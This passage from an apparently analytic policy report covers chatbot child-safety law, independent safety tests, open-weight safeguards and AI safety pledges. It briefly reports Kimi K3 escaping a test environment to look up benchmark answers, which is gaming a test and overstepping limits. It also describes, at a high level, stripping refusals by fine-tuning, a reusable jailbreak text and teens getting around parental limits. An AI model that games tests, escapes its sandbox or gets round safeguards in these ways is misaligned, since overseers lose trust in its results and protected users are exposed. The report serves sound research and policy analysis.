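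Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so her allegations never went to trial. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that October. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The app is still running while the company looks for a buyer.

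### SB 243, the FTC inquiry and other laws

California's SB 243, signed on 13 October 2025, was one of the first laws on companion chatbots. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, a definition that could include general assistants. Operators must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal users, including referral to a crisis service
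- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors.

People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 each time. From July 2027, operators must also report to the state how often they refer users to crisis services.

OpenAI's 90-minute reminder is stricter than the law's three-hour one. OpenAI introduced its first break reminders while the bill was still in the legislature, so they may have been partly anticipatory. The law doesn't require parental controls or age prediction. Its special duties apply only to users the operator knows are minors, so a company can reduce its obligations by not finding out users' ages. A separate California law, written to take effect in January 2027, is meant to close that gap by having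 phones and app stores pass a user's age group to apps.

Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to detect suicidal users and regularly remind users that they aren't talking to a human. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children away from companion chatbots unless the company could show that the chatbots wouldn't foreseeably cause certain harms. Federal law still doesn't specifically require chatbot companies to test for harm to children, according to *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for such a law.

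The FTC's inquiry, opened on 11 September 2025, questioned seven companies: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Anthropic was not included. The companies had to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children and what they do to limit it. An inquiry like this doesn't require companies to change their products, but it can still influence them because their answers may lead to enforcement later.

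### What independent tests found

OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had reduced poor responses by 65–80% after working with more than 170 mental health experts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of responses about suicide that met OpenAI's standard rose from 77% to 91%, and the share on emotional dependence rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI set the standard and ran the tests, but outside experts also reviewed more than 1,800 responses.

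In October 2025, a month after the parental controls arrived, outside testers at Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers, while acknowledging that its safeguards had improved. The next month, Common Sense Media (2025) published tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. All four had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions. Anthropic's age limit therefore hadn't made Claude any safer for teenagers who got past it.

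The most detailed test compared ChatGPT before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Researchers ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, more than 4,000 prompts in all. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk":

- ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay.
- It missed more than a quarter of the cases in which it should have referred a teenager to crisis support.
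- More than a dozen newly linked accounts produced no alerts to parents, even when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did.
- Teenagers could leave the Study Hours their parents had set by deleting a short piece of text.

Some results were worse than before the launch. The teenage mode may not have caused this, because OpenAI often updates its models and could have changed something else in the same weeks.

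OpenAI disputes the findings. It told ABC News (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026) that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. That could explain the missing alerts, since the controls would not yet be fully active on new accounts. The institute suspects instead that alerts depend on a long history of worrying conversations. Either way, a parent who links accounts during a crisis may wrongly assume that the alerts are working. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, which if anything gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

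OpenAI's objection doesn't explain why age prediction failed, since age prediction doesn't depend on parental controls. Testers registered accounts as adults and used them for many days, but ChatGPT never moved any of the accounts to the teenage version, even when a tester said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

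## Safeguards in open-weight releases

Parental alerts, age prediction and account limits work only while a company runs the chatbot, so none of them comes with an open-weight model that people download. Developers of these models still ship some safeguards by default, mainly trained refusals, but users can remove most of them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection, but only a few developers have published evidence that they do it.

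### Why a default is weaker after download

People who run a model on their own computers can leave out its filter and train it to stop refusing requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can consistently undo existing protections within several hundred training steps (small adjustments to the weights) or fewer. Only one person has to do this, because they can then publish the altered copy for others to use.

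Default safeguards still have some value, because many people who download a model or use an app built on one never alter it. A trained refusal may stop someone acting on impulse, but it does much less against someone planning an attack, which is what the biological and cyber safeguards are meant to prevent.

### Stable Diffusion's removable filter

Stability AI released the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The official code included a "safety checker" that was on by default. It converted each generated picture into a list of numbers describing the content, compared this with stored lists for 17 forbidden concepts, and blacked out the picture if any match was too close. Rando and colleagues reverse-engineered the checker in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) and found that it screened for sexual content but not violence.

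Stable Diffusion's original safety checker ran after the image had been generated, so deleting it didn't affect image quality. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI instead used a classifier to remove explicit images from the training data. Users couldn't delete this safeguard, and many complained that the new model was worse at drawing people. Two weeks later the company released version 2.1 with a looser filter, acknowledging that the first had removed too many harmless images of people.

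Stability AI had been under some pressure to act. In September 2022, Anna Eshoo, a member of the US Congress, had urged the White House to respond to the model's release, citing violent and sexual images that people had made with it. The filtering was probably a response to this pressure. Stability AI then loosened it after users complained, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat's turn limits. Anyone who disliked both new versions could keep using an old one.

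### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned pictures that a German non-profit, LAION, published in 2022. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 links to suspected child sexual abuse material. Thiel used LAION's scores for unsafe content to narrow the search, then compared the pictures with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Outside checks confirmed 1,008 of the 3,226 links.

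LAION reacted by withdrawing the dataset immediately. It published a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed, after child-protection groups helped it check the list.

The confirmed images made up only about one in 5.8 million links, so LAION lost almost no useful data by removing them. Finding them was harder, because child-protection groups restrict access to the fingerprints used to identify them. LAION would have needed these groups' help before publication too, but it had no arrangement with them until the scandal.

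Withdrawing the dataset did not affect copies that people had already downloaded or models already trained on it. Runway, which had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed the model from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people's copies remained online.

### How "Deep Ignorance" filtered biology

O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether filtering training data could permanently keep dangerous biology knowledge out of a language model. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used the full data for one model and filtered versions of it for the others.

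The filter had two stages:

- A program searched every document for words on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers and similar texts. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these words, so the program kept them without further checks.
- A small classifier read the rest and judged whether each document was about dangerous biology or just mentioned a word such as "pathogen".

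For the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist had flagged, about 8% of the main training data. This was wasteful, because the classifier cleared almost half of the flagged documents when the team used it on the final batch of training data.

The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology that are related to biological weapons but harmless to ask about. The filtered models did badly on these questions and showed no loss in unrelated subjects. The effect of filtering also withstood attempts to teach the models the missing material, lasting through up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than protections added after training could.

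O'Brien and colleagues confirmed that a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it. Circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, helped prevent this. But no defence they tested stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it documents.

The experiment is encouraging but small. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in 2026, has about 400 times as many weights as the models tested, and a larger model may work out more from the harmless science that remains in its training data. The retraining attack was also modest. It used 300 million tokens, only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and a well-funded group could use many more.

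### OpenAI's stress tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. In July, Sam Altman had delayed the release for more safety tests.

Developers of open models usually report how often the released version refuses unsafe requests. OpenAI also tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but couldn't afford to build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own training methods.

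The researchers first trained the model further to remove its refusals. It then refused almost no unsafe requests and was about as capable as before. Next, they trained it to be as good as possible at biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and separately at hacking.

The altered gpt-oss model beat OpenAI's hosted model o3 by one point on one of four OpenAI biology tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 overall. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" threshold. The company's internal safety group concluded that the altered gpt-oss hadn't reached High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity either, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

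This conclusion doesn't fit well with OpenAI's treatment of ChatGPT Agent less than three weeks earlier. That model had also scored about the same as o3, but OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. ChatGPT Agent could do more with other software, which may justify some of the difference. Still, OpenAI was more cautious about ChatGPT Agent, which it could monitor and withdraw, than about the open-weight model, which it couldn't.

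OpenAI also tested whether gpt-oss would give attackers anything new. On most of the biology tests, DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 or Alibaba's Qwen3 already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The comparison probably overstates the risk gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't give those rivals the same hostile training. But if every developer compares its model only with the last open release, small increases in risk can add up to a large one without anybody deciding to accept it.

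Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some harmful material and cut several biology datasets by about half. The cut seems to have had little effect. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. Half a dataset may still be enough to teach a model most of what the full dataset would, whereas "Deep Ignorance" removed nearly everything its filter flagged.

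The tests themselves count as anticipatory adoption. OpenAI had promised in its safety policy to assess dangerous abilities before a release, and no incident with an open model had forced it to test this extensively.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking data

In October 2026, Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, went further than OpenAI by publishing how its filtering affected the finished model. Moonshot had found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was getting better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in its general training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

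Moonshot then measured the difference with an internal test. The model gets a short hint and the source code of real software with a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to write a working attack. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) also gives scores for two other models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
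| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept about five-sixths of its improvement over K3. Anyone can now download a model that is far better at attacking software than the one Moonshot released three months earlier.

The effect was probably small partly because Moonshot filtered late. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned. Hacking is also harder to separate from useful knowledge than virology is, since much of the knowledge needed to exploit a bug is also needed to find and fix it.

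Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", meaning the frontier set by the best hosted models, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But by Moonshot's own figures, the unfiltered version of the Kimi model would have overtaken DeepSeek's open model, and the released version did not. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for example by checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

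### Did Moonshot act unprompted?

No law required Moonshot to remove the data, and no one had sued to make it do so. The filtering did little visible commercial harm. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 was still well behind the best American models.

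In August, K3 drew more attention when it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The White House had separately accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought China might soon change its approach to open weights.

China proposed export controls in October, including a ban on exporting AI technology for generating malware. That was only about a week before Moonshot's announcement, too late to have shaped the training, though it may have encouraged the company to publicise what it had done. The events of July and August came early enough to influence the training, so Moonshot's decision was probably a mixture of reactive and anticipatory adoption. Its own measurements also gave it a reason to act, and it hasn't said which came first.

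Refusals added little protection. On 9 November, five days after the weights came out, the research group FAR.AI published a test by Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The model gave harmful help on only 0.3% of direct requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Adding a short, reusable piece of text raised that to as much as 99.4%.

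### What other developers ship

Meta has done the most to make a separate filter a normal part of an open release. In December 2023, five months after Llama 2, it published Llama Guard, a language model that checks a user's message or a chatbot's reply against a list of forbidden categories. It labels the text safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, names the category. App builders can edit the list, so a medical app could allow subjects that a children's app would block.

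People who download a Llama model get no filter unless they install one, such as Llama Guard, so it isn't a default. Its main users are businesses that want to prevent harmful output from their own chatbots. Alibaba and OpenAI have since published similar filters, which, like Llama Guard, came out some months after the models they accompany.

| Developer and model | Trained refusals | Separate filter | Published safety results | Licence |
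|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) | Yes | Llama Guard 4, optional | Brief, at launch | Bans some uses; the largest companies need permission |
| Mistral, Mistral 7B Instruct (2023) | Minimal | None at launch | None at launch | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek, R1 (2025) | Yes | Only in its hosted service | Detailed, eight months later | MIT |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 (2025) | Yes | Qwen3Guard, optional, five months later | Little at launch | Apache 2.0 |
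| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Yes | gpt-oss-safeguard, optional, almost three months later | Detailed, at launch | Apache 2.0 and a short usage policy |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Yes | None known | Cyber results, at launch | Custom licence for K3, its predecessor |

Refusal training is the only safeguard that nearly all open-weight developers now ship. Mistral, a French developer, was an early exception and said its first chat model had no moderation mechanism. It added a moderation service for its hosted customers in November 2024. Chinese developers have to train refusals into the chatbots they offer in China.

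Models vary widely in how well they refuse harmful requests. In September 2025, CAISI reported that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

Newer comparisons also suggest that open-weight models have weaker safeguards. In November 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a public competition in which people tried to break the safeguards of 24 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that OpenAI's hosted GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest rate of successful attempts, at 0.3%. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's family of open-weight models, had the highest, at 11.4%. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also did worst in tests of how AI agents behave.

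A hosted model can have filters around it during a test, while an open-weight model may have only its training, so these gaps don't show that open-weight developers train their models carelessly. The gaps still affect users, because open-weight models often run without filters in practice too.

Published safety results are much rarer than refusals, at least in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, and found safety results for 31 of them (3.6%). Only nine had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests without publishing them. Moonshot's with-and-without comparison is therefore unusual, though it covers only one kind of risk.

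Licences are the weakest of these protections. The MIT and Apache licences allow almost any use, including removing a model's refusals. Meta's licence bans uses such as developing weapons, but Meta would have to find out who had broken the terms, and a licence is unlikely to deter a criminal. Some restrictions aren't about safety. The one clause Moonshot added to the MIT licence for Kimi K2, quoted in Willison (2026), required large commercial products to display the model's name. Moonshot then gave K3 a more restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

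### Which laws cover open releases

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers from most of the technical documentation it requires for general-purpose models, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was trained with almost four times that many.

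Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model also doesn't qualify for the exemption if its licence restricts companies above a certain number of users. Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so Meta's models would not qualify.

Open-source AI systems are not exempt from the Act's bans or its rules on marking AI content, so the new ban on systems that make fake intimate images applies to them. Enforcement is harder when somebody has altered a downloaded image generator and shared it anonymously.

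California's SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, so a developer whose model is large enough to be covered must publish a transparency report whether it sells access or gives the weights away. But the law doesn't require safeguards that survive retraining.

The state's AI Transparency Act deals more directly with what happens after a developer hands over a system. A company covered by the Act that licenses its image generator to others must require them by contract to keep the hidden marks working. From January 2027, sites that host generators for download also may not knowingly offer any that don't add such marks. Many apps built on open image models leave their pictures unmarked, and this rule could help because a few large sites host most of the popular models.

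China's draft export controls would ban exports of malware generators and restrict exports of AI tools that find software vulnerabilities. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A general model such as K3.1 Pro can do much of what a specialised vulnerability finder does, so Moonshot may need a licence for its next release, depending on the final wording.

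## Whether public pledges change what companies ship

The largest developers promised governments some AI safeguards before most laws requiring them took effect. These pledges probably led companies to introduce some image watermarks and publish some safety policies sooner. They seem to have had less effect where they were vague or where outsiders couldn't check whether companies kept them.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

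In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024. The table gives the average score for each commitment.

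| Commitment | What users might notice | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | Nothing directly | 35% |
| Share information about risks with governments and each other | Nothing | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | Nothing | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | A bounty scheme | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | A mark or a detector | 92% |
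| Report models' abilities, limits and safety tests | A model or system card | 64% |
| Work on societal risks, including privacy and harm to children | Possibly new protections, but the text names none | 55% |
| Use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer | Nothing directly | 35% |

The promise to mark sound and images is the only one that clearly describes a product feature. Most of the others concern work inside the company, which may make a model safer without users knowing.

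The July 2023 White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. It is unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of each new release. If it meant July 2023, OpenAI owed the public a safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025. If it meant the day of release, OpenAI could argue, as it did, that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model.

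The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed in Seoul in May 2024, addressed severe risks. Nine of the companies had also signed the White House commitments. The others included Mistral, Samsung, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. The companies mainly promised to publish a safety policy with capability thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The commitments didn't require any particular feature, but a policy like this can lead to one. Anthropic's policy led it to add filters to Claude Opus 4.

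The timing suggests that the Seoul deadline prompted several companies to publish policies. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published a policy or a draft in the first days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit. But the pledge doesn't explain the best-known safeguards, because Anthropic and OpenAI, whose policies led to the most expensive filters, had published those policies before Seoul.

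### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that kept the original wording. Two researchers independently answered each question for each company, 480 answers in all. A company got a point only if its own published documents showed it had done what it promised. The two researchers agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

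Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague. "Protecting children", for instance, could mean blocking abusive images or monitoring how young children use a chatbot. When in doubt, the team gave credit for any constructive step.

The average score was 52%, according to the published summary by Wang and colleagues. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%.

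The lowest average was for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. (Palantir has full marks in the paper's detailed table but apparently none in its summary, so the table's average is 23%, with ten zeros.) A company that scored zero may still have good security but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves.

That excuse doesn't apply to bounties, because a company has to advertise a reward before outsiders can claim it. Eight companies also scored zero on bounties, so the bounty scores are better evidence than the security scores that some companies hadn't done what they promised.

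The high score for watermarks is also misleading, because half of the companies didn't make sound or image models, and most of those got full marks for having nothing to watermark. Among the eight that did make them, the average was still about 84%. Six got full marks, Stability AI got 75% and Apple got zero.

Companies' preference for keeping some promises over others is clearest in their public reporting. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues point out that the market already rewards companies for reporting capabilities, so the companies would probably have reported them without a pledge.

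### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended, so the two-month head start explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

The scores seem to have more to do with what kind of company signed than with when it signed. Six of the seven early signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, and they averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, signed on the same day but isn't a member, and it scored 37%, below the average for the later group. Inflection is an unusual case, though, because it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in early 2024.

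Some of the commitments were also a poor fit for the later signatories. The White House asked much the same of all 16 companies, including some that mostly didn't develop models and had few weights to protect.

### What the scores can't show

The study measures what companies disclosed, which can differ a lot from what they did. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two organisations that fight child sexual exploitation. Eight months after the scoring period ended, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic" conversations with children. Google scored 86% for public reporting three months before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

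The watermarking scores have the same problem. Fifteen of the 16 companies got the point for tools that recognise their own output, but some got it only because they had no such output. When Indicator and WITNESS later checked a different group of large companies, many didn't appear to have a public detector.

The study also can't show whether the pledge changed anything, because it didn't score the companies before they signed and had no comparison group that never signed. OpenAI published its GPT-4 system card before the pledge, so it would have earned some of its points anyway. Google released its image watermark a month after signing, which is a short time to build one, so the pledge may have affected the release date more than the decision to develop it.

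Other scorecards allow a rough comparison between signatories and non-signatories. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Midjourney, which had signed neither pledge, did as badly as xAI, which had signed the Seoul pledge. The company Writer had also signed neither, but its score rose, while Meta and OpenAI, which had signed both, stopped disclosing some information.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had a panel of experts grade seven companies on 33 indicators for its AI Safety Index of July 2025. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+. Zhipu AI, which had signed in Seoul, and DeepSeek, which hadn't, both got an F. Neither scorecard covers enough companies to rule out an effect of signing, but a signature alone is a poor guide to how a company behaves.

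### Do pledges lead to laws or delay them?

Supporters can point out that pledges come sooner than laws. The EU's rules on marking AI images took effect three years after the companies promised the White House they would mark them. Pledges also let companies try different methods before a legislature fixes one in law, and give them a reason to agree on common standards. The Frontier Model Forum has published technical reports partly meant to help its members keep their promises.

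A pledge can also become the basis for a law. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues, and the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* promised an executive order and work on bipartisan legislation. Congress didn't pass a law, but California's SB 53 turned the promises to publish safety policies and model reports into legal duties.

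Critics worry that a pledge makes a problem look solved. Nobody punishes a company that breaks its promise, and the White House set up no way to monitor the 2023 commitments. The next president cancelled the executive order that followed them, and although the commitments remained in place, the government had lost interest in enforcing them.

The politics of 2026 provide some evidence for this worry. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the September pledge as a stopgap while President Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated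 the pledge as if the job were done.

But Trump opposed new rules anyway, so the pledge may be more a result of the deadlock than a cause. The earlier pledges also didn't stop California, New York or the EU from legislating. And not all the signatories want to avoid a law. OpenAI proposed one in June in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), though presumably one it would find acceptable.

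The argument that pledges delay laws is therefore plausible for the US Congress but weak elsewhere. Pledges seem most useful when a legislature is willing to turn them into law, because companies have already publicly called the requirements reasonable.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord followed incidents in which AI models got into other organisations' computer systems, including Hugging Face's.

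The accord calls for four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
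- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

None of this is a feature that users would see. The controls might lead a company to add a filter or hold back a model, but the accord doesn't require either. It also creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and the text leaves open turning it into law later.

The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on five dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The White House now names SpaceX, which owns xAI, as the sixth company.

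| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little beyond the company's word |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if published |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards, if published |
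| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Whether the committee met, if the company reports it |

By early December none of these deadlines had passed, so it was too early to say whether the companies would keep their promises. The promise about the board is weaker than the others. The companies only "will aim" to hold that meeting on time, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

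Anthropic has published enough to check its progress on outside evaluation. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The six-person team works in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require the team to remove some sensitive findings before publication.

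The accord probably wasn't the main reason for this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the accord, but also a promise that Dario Amodei had made earlier in September. The company had named the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator on 18 September, 11 days before the signing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test advanced models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces those talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. For these three companies, the accord mostly set a date for something they were already considering. Its effect may be easier to see at Meta, Nvidia or xAI.

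The accord improves on the 2023 commitments because it now has deadlines and the government has put somebody in charge of following it up. The task force has a working group on the accord and is building a system for companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, in October.

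The accord does less to fix the problem that Wang and colleagues considered most serious, the lack of public evidence. They had recommended that companies publish a report on what they did to keep each promise. The accord's December deadlines don't cover such a report, and it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet its deadline by hiring an auditor by December 31, and the public might never learn what the auditor found.

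Auditors also have no agreed way to do the job. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators inside a company may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them. Even a well-funded auditor may struggle, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for testing them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

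## What makes a safeguard a default

Pledges to governments explain only some of what developers ship. A simpler explanation starts with their customers:

1. Developers ship safeguards unprompted when their customers value them.
2. Some safeguards mainly protect other people, and cost users convenience or the developer money.
3. Developers therefore make those safeguards defaults only under outside pressure.

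The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Even if customers don't care about a safeguard, a company may have its own reasons to ship it, such as its founders' beliefs or the interests of another part of its business. The argument works only if such reasons are usually weak.

### Do developers ship what customers value?

Safeguards that ship by default usually also make the product more attractive to customers. Refusal training arrived as part of a method that made models much more useful, and Microsoft turns on content filters for businesses, which probably want to avoid embarrassment.

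IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, although no law required it to disclose so much. Its business customers value openness, which makes openness more profitable, and the next two companies in the index, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses. But Amazon does too, and it finished in a middle group that averaged only 36. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency, not pressures on the whole industry.

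Customers may also not value a safeguard that would protect them. The users who tried the flattering GPT-4o update before its launch seemed to like it. Teenagers have little reason to ask for parental controls, and parents may not know how their children use chatbots.

### Do companies overlook harm to other people?

Some safeguards, such as blocks on fake nudes, clearly protect people who aren't customers. When the cost of such a safeguard falls, as it did with Anthropic's weapons classifiers, the developer needs less pressure to keep it.

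*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used financial filings as a broader test of which AI harms companies treat as risks to themselves. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The study took 1,901 incidents since 2016 and checked whether the companies involved had disclosed that type of risk before the incident or did so in their next filing. Language models did most of the classification and agreed closely with a human coder on samples.

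The filings covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet, which owns Google, had disclosed the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

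A company that lists many risks in its filings will match many incidents by chance. To measure this effect, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents 1,000 times. By chance alone, filings made before the incident would have listed the risk for 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society. The filings actually listed it for 62% of system failures and 1% of harms to society.

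Companies can disclose a risk without preventing it, and the sample leaves out private companies such as OpenAI. Still, the gap supports the idea that companies give more attention to a harm when someone can penalize them for it.

### Do these safeguards need outside pressure?

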